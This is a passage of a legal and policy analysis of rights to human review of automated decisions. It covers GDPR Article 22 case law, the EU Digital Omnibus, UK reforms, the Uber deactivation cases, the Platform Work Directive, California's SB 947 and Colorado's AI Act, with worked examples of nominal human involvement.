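A credit agency in this position needs one of the three exceptions. SCHUFA's best candidate was a provision of German data protection law, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was valid. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges. It added that a law authorising automated decisions must give people at least human intervention, a chance to express their view and a way to contest the decision. The text of paragraph 3 guarantees those rights only under the contract and consent exceptions, so the ruling extends them to decisions authorised by law.

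The judgment also makes review more useful by placing it at the agency. A bank employee can disregard a bad score for one loan, but the next lender will receive the same score. The agency can correct the data behind the score, which helps with every later application.

It is less clear when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, because the Court gave no numerical threshold. If 300 applicants have low scores, a bank that refuses 291 of them is almost certainly letting the score decide, whereas one that refuses 210 may be giving real weight to other factors. An applicant knows only about her own refusal, so she would need the bank's figures, or a regulator willing to ask for them, to show which kind of bank refused her.

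### What a person needs to know in order to contest

OQ's problem came back to the Court in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy enough. CK obtained a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the check, but the Vienna city authority declined to enforce it because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed enough. CK challenged this before a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice how much information a person can demand.

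The Court said the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It based this partly on Article 22(3), since people cannot express a useful view or contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

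Suppose the agency told CK that three changes of address in two years had lowered the score, and that CK would have passed with only one. If CK had lived in the same flat for six years, the mistake would be obvious. CK would learn much less from a statement that the agency "considers address history", and might not find the mistake at all in a list of 200 coefficients.

This kind of explanation exposes wrong data better than it exposes a bad model. If CK really had moved three times, CK would learn from it that the moves had counted, but not whether people who move often are worse at paying their phone bills. Someone would have to test the model on many customers to find that out.

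The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a business secret is at stake. Companies therefore cannot be the sole judges of their own secrecy claims, but the process is slow for someone who wants a phone contract. CK had already won once and still needed another round of litigation to establish what that win entitled CK to.

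### The nominal human decision

The prohibition and the right to human review under paragraph 3 both apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, neither applies. The drafters apparently assumed that a person whose case a human had decided would not need another human to review it.

That assumption is reasonable if the first human did the job properly, but not if an employee formally approved what the software proposed without really examining it. The authorities' 2018 guidelines tried to prevent this by stating that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

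So a rubber stamp is not enough under the law, but the company is the first to judge whether its human review is more than that. It designs the process, holds the logs and tells the customer that "a member of our team" made the decision. A customer who doubts this has to prove that the employee barely looked at the case, usually without knowing who the employee was. Some people have succeeded, including drivers who took Uber and Ola to an Amsterdam appeal court in 2023, but most people who are refused a loan will never try.

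Suppose a bank's software wrongly recommends refusing 100 applicants. If the bank openly lets the software decide under the contract exception, all 100 can demand that an employee re-examine their cases. If an employee instead skims the recommendations first and stops five of the mistakes, the other 95 are still wrongly refused, and they are worse off than under the exception because the bank will tell them that Article 22 doesn't apply.

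They also lose part of the right to an explanation, because the right CK relied on, in Article 15 of the GDPR, is tied to automated decisions covered by Article 22. They can still request their data, have errors in it corrected and complain to a regulator, but none of these lets them require the bank to reconsider the loan.

Even a regulator with full access to the logs may find the evidence hard to interpret. An employee who agrees with the software in 98 of 100 cases may be deferring to it, or the software may be right in those 98 cases. It helps to know how long he spends on each file and whether he sees anything apart from the recommendation. A bank could also put files with known errors into his queue and count how many he catches, although Article 22 does not require such a test.

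SCHUFA closes part of the gap, because an agency's score can count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. But the case involved two separate organisations, and it is not settled how far its reasoning applies when a bank calculates the score itself and its own employee makes the final decision.

Lawmakers can also avoid the problem by dropping "solely". The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing. They can ask for an explanation and a review of the decision, even if an employee took part in the original decision. Colorado's test is whether a system materially influenced a decision. Both tests have borderline cases, but a company can't avoid them just by having an employee confirm the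 system's output.

### The proposal to rewrite the article

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It replaces the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a permission. An important decision "may be based solely on automated processing" but "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies.

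The Commission also loosened the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An accompanying recital added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. That comparison covers only automated methods, so it would never lead a company to use a human instead.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticized both changes in March 2026. *Beyond Simplification* argues that moving from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions would make automated decisions look generally acceptable. Taken literally, the two versions allow the same things, since "only where A, B or C" and "not unless A, B or C" mean the same thing. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might be less strict about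 conditions on a permission. The Commission's wording was clearer than the current article in one respect, because nobody could have mistaken it for a right that people must first invoke.

The objection to the new necessity test is more serious. EDRi points out that necessity normally means there is no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. Suppose a lender advertises loan decisions within 60 seconds. No employee can read a file that fast, so the lender can say that automation is necessary to perform what it offers, even though it could make the same loans by deciding the next day. EDRi calls this reasoning circular because the company designs the service around automation and then cites that design as proof that it needs automation.

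A looser test has some merit. Requiring that no human could do the job would make the contract exception almost useless, since a company could in theory always hire more staff. The authorities already accepted in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to sift them. But that example depends on an exceptional volume of applications, and the Commission's wording contains no such limit, so a lender with 40 applications a day could have used it too.

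The Commission proposed replacing only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the right to human review would have remained. Under the change, humans would therefore have reviewed more decisions afterwards instead of making them beforehand. EDRi doubts that this review would achieve much at scale, because reviewers often have little time, information or authority to change anything.

The change could also affect claims under other laws. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, warns that platform workers use GDPR rights to obtain evidence for such claims. Weaker rules on access or automated decisions could make breaches of those laws harder to prove, even though the laws would remain in force.

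### What the Council did with it

The proposal can become law only if the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament agree on a text. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 10 or 11 February 2026 (documents published by the Council give both dates).

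The first compromise text, which the Council's presidency circulated on 20 February, removed the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and recommended that negotiators reject any attempt to reopen the article. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also reported that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present".

That was accurate in March, but in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), dated 17 April, the presidency presented a new version of Article 22 at the request of several member states. It said it had also taken further account of the authorities' joint opinion in preparing the whole text. The new version kept the prohibition with limited exemptions, but a recital stated that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken without automation.

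A Council of the EU draft of 21 May follows the same approach. It restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The recital still contains the looser reading of necessity, so EDRi's main objection to the Commission's proposal would still apply in part, even though the member states rejected the permission wording. A lender would cite the recital, although it binds courts less than an article does.

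Two other parts of the May draft affect people who want to contest a decision. The draft would relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, but not where the controller makes automated decisions under Article 22. It would also let a controller refuse an access request if the person has an "abusive intention", with the burden of proof on the controller. People like OQ and CK find out what happened through access requests, so their ability to contest a decision would depend partly on how strictly regulators police such refusals.

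The Council presidency had a draft negotiating mandate ready in June (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Governments then took the item off the agenda because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the industry association AAVIT. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

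Neither that law firm's summary nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the changes. The May draft is therefore a good indication of what the Council wants, but it does not prove what the October text contains. Provisions have been dropped and brought back before. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the privacy group noyb, the presidency dropped a separate article on using personal data for AI in April, and governments approved a version of it in October.

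The current Article 22 remains in force for now. By early November 2026, Parliament had not adopted a position, and talks with the Council could not begin until it did. The Commission's original wording could still return during those talks. The Paypers reports that most members of the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, lean towards looser digital rules, while centre-left members have tried to keep the existing ones.

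### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

The general prohibition is gone, so a company may let software make significant decisions on its own without showing that this is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the person has consented. The company still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and this cannot be the new basis called "recognised legitimate interests". Stricter conditions, close to the old ones, apply when a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

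In return, the safeguards now apply to every significant decision that software makes alone. Under Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The law now provides for human review of these decisions but rarely requires a human to make them in the first place.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that human reviewers must have an active role, not a token one. They should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information and have the authority and competence to go against it.

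Supporters of the change can point out that companies no longer have to argue about what is "necessary" for a contract, and that people have the same core rights whichever legal basis a company uses. The Act may also give companies less reason to have an employee make decisions in name only. An EU lender that does this can escape both the prohibition and the duty to offer review, while a UK lender would escape only the duty to offer review, because it no longer faces the general prohibition.

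Article 22C of the UK GDPR applies only where meaningful human involvement is missing. So a UK applicant whose refusal an employee only skimmed, like an applicant in Germany, has to show that the employee's involvement was not meaningful before she can demand a proper human review.

Critics such as the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, opposed the change because it shifts the burden onto the people affected. Suppose a lender's software misreads salaries from one employer. Staff deciding those applications themselves might notice the pattern, but under the new rule no employee has to open the files until an applicant complains. Some applicants will instead assume the software was right, and others will borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

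Article 22D also lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out approvals that take a few seconds, or to declare them sufficient, in which case the people affected would lose their right to a review.

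## Platform work: a human must decide to close an account

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how much an employee must do for a decision not to be "solely automated" under GDPR Article 22. Drivers had brought three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with help from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and scored them for fraud. In one of the cases, the judges also had to decide whether a human had really made the decision to close the drivers' accounts.

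### The risk team in Krakow

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to a law firm's summary, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, these employees had to look at facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed a fraud. Uber told all four drivers that the closure was final, but described the alleged behaviour to only one.

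Formally, this process satisfies a human-decision rule, and De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that a lower court accepted it in 2021. The appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Krakow team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had therefore not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

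The ruling is about proof. The employees in Krakow may have read every file carefully, but Uber held the records and produced nothing that would let a judge tell whether they had done so or had only clicked through.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible. The driver also lost the claim to an explanation, apparently because the court read the GDPR's right to an explanation as limited to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020.

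The court ordered Uber to explain itself to the other three and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The union warned of a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments seriously enforced the rules.

### The fine of August 2026

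Three years later, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivations in which it found no human involvement. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a complaint that a human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority objected to temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

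Uber told Reuters that it would appeal, according to *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Uber also said it had discontinued the policies in question years ago.

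Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out the fraud suspensions. Having a human make those 126 decisions would have taken little time. At an hour per driver, one employee could have finished them in just over three working weeks.

The Dutch authority had already fined Uber over two other issues in the same complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The fine for automated deactivations came six years after the original complaint and concerned events from 2018 to 2022. A driver who lost her income in 2019 has received nothing from the fine itself, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

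### Article 10: a human takes the decision

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, leaves less room for this kind of dispute. Article 10(5) provides that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike GDPR Article 22, it has no exceptions for consent or contracts.

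The words "restrict" and "suspend" matter most in practice because they extend the rule to temporary holds. Under Article 10(5), the courier whose deliveries looked fraudulent because of the misplaced map pin keeps working until a person reviews her file and decides otherwise, even if the platform only wants to block her for two days.

Platforms can fairly object that Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that her driver is drunk, software could suspend him within a second, but the article requires an employee on the night shift to make the decision. An employee needs only a minute or two to act on a report like that, and a large platform can pay for a night shift. A company with 80 drivers in one town may find it harder to do so.

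The phrase "equivalent detriment" extends the rule to some decisions that leave the account open, though it is not yet clear which ones. For example, a platform could stop offering a courier deliveries without closing her account. If she gets none for a month, the effect is the same as a suspension, but if she gets 30 percent fewer, a court will have to decide whether the loss is large enough.

The rest of Article 10 concerns oversight of the system as a whole. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms need enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must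 take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

Article 10 requires the platform to correct its system, which GDPR Article 22(3) does not. The platform would have to move the map pin if an evaluation showed that it was leading to unlawful closures. But this duty covers only future decisions, and Article 10 does not require the platform to search for couriers whose accounts it has already closed because of the same pin.

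### Article 11: reasons, review and repair

Article 11 adds a rule on human review after the decision. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must name a contact person she can discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for finished work, the platform must give her written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

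The word "supported" makes this right broader than the one in the Amsterdam case. The driver whom Uber interviewed could have demanded an explanation under Article 11, because software had helped select him as a suspect.

The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but it puts the duty on "the digital labour platform" and doesn't explicitly require a human to conduct the review, or the reviewer to be someone other than the person who closed the account. Governments could make both requirements explicit in national law. Without the second, the person who closed the account may also review that decision.

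If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must rectify it, or offer compensation if it can't. It must also act to prevent similar decisions, as under Article 10. Requiring an infringement of rights may exclude factual mistakes, which do not obviously infringe a right. The courier would have to argue, for example, that closing her account over a misplaced pin breached her contract or the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

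The deadlines don't fit together well either. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks of receiving it, but must rectify a decision within two weeks of adopting it. Suppose it closes a worker's account on 1 March and she requests a review on 12 March. The platform may reply as late as 26 March, 11 days after it should have reopened the account.

Requesting a review also does not suspend the closure, so the worker cannot work while she waits. Article 11 mentions compensation only where rectification is impossible. To be compensated for the lost weeks, she would have to rely on Article 18, which gives workers a right to redress, including adequate compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive.

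The two articles together protect workers differently depending on the decision:

| Decision | Who may take it | What the worker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict, suspend or close an account | Only a human | Read the written reasons and request a review |
| Refuse to pay for finished work | Software, unless the harm equals that of a suspension | Read the written reasons and request a review |
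| Offer a delivery to someone else, or set its price | Software | Ask for an explanation and probably request a review |
| Close the account of a "business user" | Only a human | Nothing under Article 11 |

It is unclear which decisions workers can ask to have reviewed. They can request a review of "the decisions referred to in paragraph 1", but that paragraph mentions both the serious decisions and, in connection with explanations, every decision that a system takes or supports. On the broader reading, a courier could ask for a review of a single €4 delivery fee.

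Some drivers want more than a review of pay and job offers. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim from 2026, a foundation argues that Uber violates GDPR Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that no exception applies. A few cents less on every ride can cost drivers more over a year than a short suspension, but no employee can approve each offer in the seconds that a passenger waits. If the foundation wins on every point, Uber would have to change how it sets pay and allocates rides or find a law that authorises what it does now. Requiring a human to check the pricing formula before Uber introduces it would be more workable than requiring one to check every price.

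### Who is left out

The directive's rules on algorithms apply whether or not the worker is an employee. Article 10(5) therefore requires a human decision for self-employed couriers too, which matters because platforms often dispute that they employ their couriers.

But Article 11 does not apply to "business users", a term the directive takes from a 2019 regulation on online platforms. It covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade or profession. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app could be one. A human would still have to make any decision to close her account, but she would have no right under Article 11 to written reasons or a review. She would have some protection under the 2019 regulation, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints.

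It's less clear whether an Uber driver is a business user. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber's main service in Spain was a transport service, not merely an online intermediary service. If the same is true elsewhere, Uber's drivers fall outside the 2019 definition and can use Article 11. Platforms that have long insisted they are only intermediaries would have another reason to do so, because that status could prevent their drivers from using Article 11.

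The directive extends its limits on data use to recruitment, and applicants must receive information about the systems that assess them, but Articles 10 and 11 don't mention recruitment. If software rejects a courier's application for an account, she probably has to rely on GDPR Article 22. The directive also excludes platforms that mainly help people rent out property or resell goods, and it doesn't cover ordinary employers, such as a warehouse that uses similar software to dismiss staff.

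### What "taken by a human being" demands

The directive does not define what it means for a human to take a decision. On the weakest reading, an employee could meet the requirement by clicking "confirm" on a file the software had prepared. Article 10 requires the staff who oversee and evaluate the system to have competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require the same of the person who decides to close an account.

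One argument for a stricter reading of Article 10(5) rests on the word "taken". If the employee would have confirmed whatever the software proposed, the software took the decision and he passed it on. A stricter reading would also fit the Amsterdam judgment, in which the number of employees who had to agree made no difference. A weaker argument is that Article 10(5) would otherwise add nothing to the GDPR, under which token involvement already counts as none. Even on a looser reading, Article 10(5) would be worth having because it removes the GDPR's exceptions.

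It follows that a platform needs records from which an outsider can see that the employee's work affected the outcome. For each file, these would include who decided and when, what he could see besides the software's recommendation, what the worker replied if anyone asked her, and his reasons in his own words. The platform would also need totals, which Uber could not give the court. Compare two platforms whose software proposes 2,000 suspensions a month:

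- Employees at the first contact 600 workers, refuse 140 proposals and spend 11 minutes on a typical file.
- Employees at the second contact nobody, refuse six proposals and spend 40 seconds.

The second platform might have better software, so its refusals alone prove little. But with no contact and 40 seconds per file, its employees had almost no chance of noticing a misplaced map pin. The first platform's approach is not expensive. At 11 minutes each, 2,000 files take about 367 hours, roughly a month's work for two or three people.

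Asking the courier is probably the most useful step, since faulty location data can't show the employee that she stood at the right gate. Yet the directive doesn't require the platform to hear her before suspending her. The platform doesn't have to give her written reasons until the day the suspension takes effect, so it can meet every deadline and still decide without the best evidence.

Under Article 21, courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential evidence, although an order is of little use if the platform never kept the records. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling, the greater of €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The risk of a fine gives a platform good reason to keep records that show its employees' work.

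### From the directive to national law

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Until a government has done so, a courier generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Her protection against an automated suspension therefore depends on the country she works in. If that country hasn't adopted the rules yet, she can still rely on GDPR Article 22, but it has exceptions and the meaning of "solely" is disputed.

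Article 10(5) goes further than the laws on algorithms at work that Spain and Italy passed before the EU acted. Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees and entitles works councils to learn the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. An Italian decree of 2022 instead gave individual workers a right to information about automated systems, but lawmakers narrowed it the following year to fully automated systems. An Italian employer could then avoid the duty to inform workers by giving an employee a part in the decision, as under the GDPR.

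Compared with Article 11, the Spanish law gives better access to the system's rules than to the reasons for one rider's suspension. A works council might notice that the model treats 300 metres as proof of fraud, while the rider would rely on ordinary dismissal law to contest her suspension. Italy has had a rule since 2019 that platforms may not exclude self-employed delivery riders, or offer them less work, because they declined jobs, whether a person or a system decides. None of these laws required a human to decide whether to close an account, so Spain and Italy both had to add that requirement for Article 10(5). The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to reduce the protection workers already have.

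### California's rule on firing

At the end of its 2026 session, California's Legislature approved a related rule for employers in general, Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill concerns automated decision systems. *SB 947* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. It would be the first such law in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

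According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the text that lawmakers passed bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must notify the worker, give her access to data and have a human review the case. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, adds that the human must "review and corroborate" the decision.

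Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker because her faulty scanner recorded few parcels. The employer can't fire her on the recommendation alone. If her manager relies mainly on it, he has to corroborate it, which ordinarily means finding support elsewhere, such as in what her supervisor saw. Rereading the scanner data would not be enough. Requiring corroboration is more concrete than requiring, as the directive does, that the decision be "taken by a human being", and it would probably catch the error.

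If the manager says the score was only one of four things he considered, the duties that depend on the word "primarily" no longer apply. The worker can hardly challenge him, because she would need the data to show that the score decided the matter, and she gets that data only if it did. Article 11 of the EU directive avoids this problem by covering every decision that a system "supported".

Newsom had vetoed SB 7, a broader bill by the same senator, in 2025. It would have required detailed advance notice whenever an employer used AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Bills to Watch in the Next Two Weeks* (2025). HR Dive reported that Newsom shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. SB 947 focuses on discipline and firing, and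 requires notice when a decision rests mainly on the software. It keeps SB 7's ban on firing by software alone.

The change may mean that the bill no longer covers app couriers. SB 7 explicitly covered deactivation, and so did SB 947 in early June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Summaries from when the bill passed mention only discipline and termination. If lawmakers removed deactivation, a delivery app could argue that a courier is an independent contractor, so closing her account is not termination.

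## Colorado: automated decisions allowed, human review afterwards

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, was due to start on 1 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act*. Lawmakers later postponed it to 30 June. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

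The new Act lets software decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a home, a loan or a college place. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask a human to review it. No human has to decide first, so the Act is closer to the UK's new rules than to GDPR Article 22.

### The two appeal clauses

The 2024 law would have required companies to offer "an opportunity to appeal" an adverse decision. The appeal would have had to "allow for human review" if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's interest, for example because the delay might endanger her life. Under the 2026 Act, a person may request "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", and the company must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

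The 2024 wording kept the appeal even where human review was impossible, so a company could have offered an automated review instead. The 2026 Act has no separate appeal, so it gives the person no right to reconsideration if human review isn't commercially reasonable.

The exception has also become easier for companies to use. It is almost always technically feasible for an employee to open a file and read it, so few companies could have relied on the 2024 version. Whether human review is commercially reasonable depends partly on its cost.

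In return, the 2026 Act defines human review, and a reviewer who defaults to the system's output doesn't meet the definition. The 2024 law did not define it, so glancing at a score and confirming it might have been enough.

Lawmakers also dropped most of the duties that concerned the system as a whole. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists among them a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme, annual impact assessments and a duty to report to the attorney general within 90 days. The annual assessments would have given companies a chance to find errors before anyone appealed. Because the duties were mainly about discrimination, companies might still have missed a fault that affected everyone alike, such as a program that misread every salary paid in euros. Under the new Act, a company can wait for people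 to complain, and it owes them only case correction.

### From the first notice to the answer

Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat in Denver. The letting company's screening software wrongly matches her to the eviction record of another tenant with the same name and gives her a risk score of 82 out of 100. An employee sees the score and refuses her application on 1 March 2027.

Before using the software, the company had to give clear notice that it would. A prominent public posting is enough, such as a link beside the online application form. She may never have read the notice, and it did not entitle her to ask for a human decision instead.

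Within 30 days of the refusal, the company must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to ask for more information, including the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

The Act leaves the details to the attorney general's department, the Colorado Department of Law. The department's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have given her most of the information she needed. It required companies to state the principal reasons for a decision specifically and, if a score was among them, to disclose the score and the data behind it. One of the draft's examples was a tenant who had to pay a larger deposit because her rental history and credit score had produced a risk score of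 82.

The department weakened this in its next draft, on 6 October. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the new draft removed the separate requirement to state the principal reasons, although some examples still mention them. The company would still have to describe the software's role specifically and accurately, and say whether the software rejected her automatically or worked from incomplete information. So she might learn that a screening score counted against her, but not that an eviction did.

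She can request her personal data to find the eviction, then ask the company to correct it. But the Act does not require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The company could delete the eviction without changing the score or the refusal, so she also needs to request a review.

Under the Act, the reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, which here means the applicant's rental history and not only the score. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the score's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced it. The company can withhold source code and other trade secrets.

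The October draft added that the reviewer must understand the subject, consider the affected person's individual circumstances and be free from pressure or retaliation. An outside reviewer may conduct the review if the contract protects individual decisions from the company's influence. Software that scores or recommends may not conduct the review, though a tool that only summarises or translates documents may help.

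The October draft also set most of the deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of an adverse outcome | 30 days after the decision | The Act |
| Answer to a request for more about the software | 15 days | October draft |
| Answer to a request for data or a correction | 45 days | October draft |
| Acknowledgment of a request for review | 10 days | October draft |
| Completed review and answer | 45 days | October draft |

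The 10-day and 45-day review deadlines were already in the August draft, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, and they remained in the October draft after a round of comments. The department adopted its final rules around 20 November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), and could have changed the deadlines then. The October draft is therefore a good but not conclusive guide to the final text.

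If the company used all the time available, she would receive the disclosure on 31 March. If she then asked for her data, she might not see the eviction until 15 May. The answer to a review requested that day would be due on 29 June, 120 days after the refusal. She could save 45 days by requesting the data and the review together, but she would have to contest the decision without knowing what had gone wrong. Either way, the flat would probably have been let to someone else. For comparison, the EU's Platform Work Directive gives a platform two weeks to answer a request for review.

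The August draft included a form of suspensive effect, requiring companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. Someone whose bank wants to close her account, for example, could keep using it. The requirement would help our applicant only if the company kept the flat empty, which it would be unlikely to consider possible for four months. It is uncertain whether the adopted rules include this requirement.

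### When a company may refuse to review

The words "to the extent commercially reasonable" apply only to the review, so a company can't use them to avoid telling someone how to correct her data.

Under the October draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the harm can be reversed and how useful the available evidence is. It also depends on the company's size and capacity, the extra cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of reviewers, and no single factor is decisive.

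A large lender would find it hard to argue that human review costs too much. If it refused 20,000 loan applications a year and 2 percent of those applicants asked for a review, it would have 400 reviews to do. At an hour each, one employee could finish them in ten weeks. An employer that had rejected 5,000 applicants for a single job would have a better argument, especially if a third of them asked for a review and the person it hired had already started work.

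It isn't clear how reversibility should affect whether a decision is reviewed. An irreversible loss is more serious, which is a reason to review the decision. But a review can't restore what the person lost, so the company may object that it would be paying for a purely symbolic review.

The department's October draft presumes that human review is commercially reasonable if a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome.

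That last ground could remove much of the protection. Suppose the Denver applicant is homeless, and the company lets the flat to someone else the next day. The company can no longer give her that flat, so it can argue that a review couldn't change the outcome. If that argument succeeded, she would lose the presumption in favour of review because the harm was irreversible. The department may have meant only cases where the evidence allows one result. Even on that reading, a human check before the refusal would have been worth more to her than the presumption.

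The adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. If the department kept the October approach, a company can decline when the factors weigh against review or when it can rebut the presumption. The company that made the decision also makes the initial judgment about whether it can decline review.

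### Influence without the final say

The Act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The 2024 law's "substantial factor" test was broader in that respect, because the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

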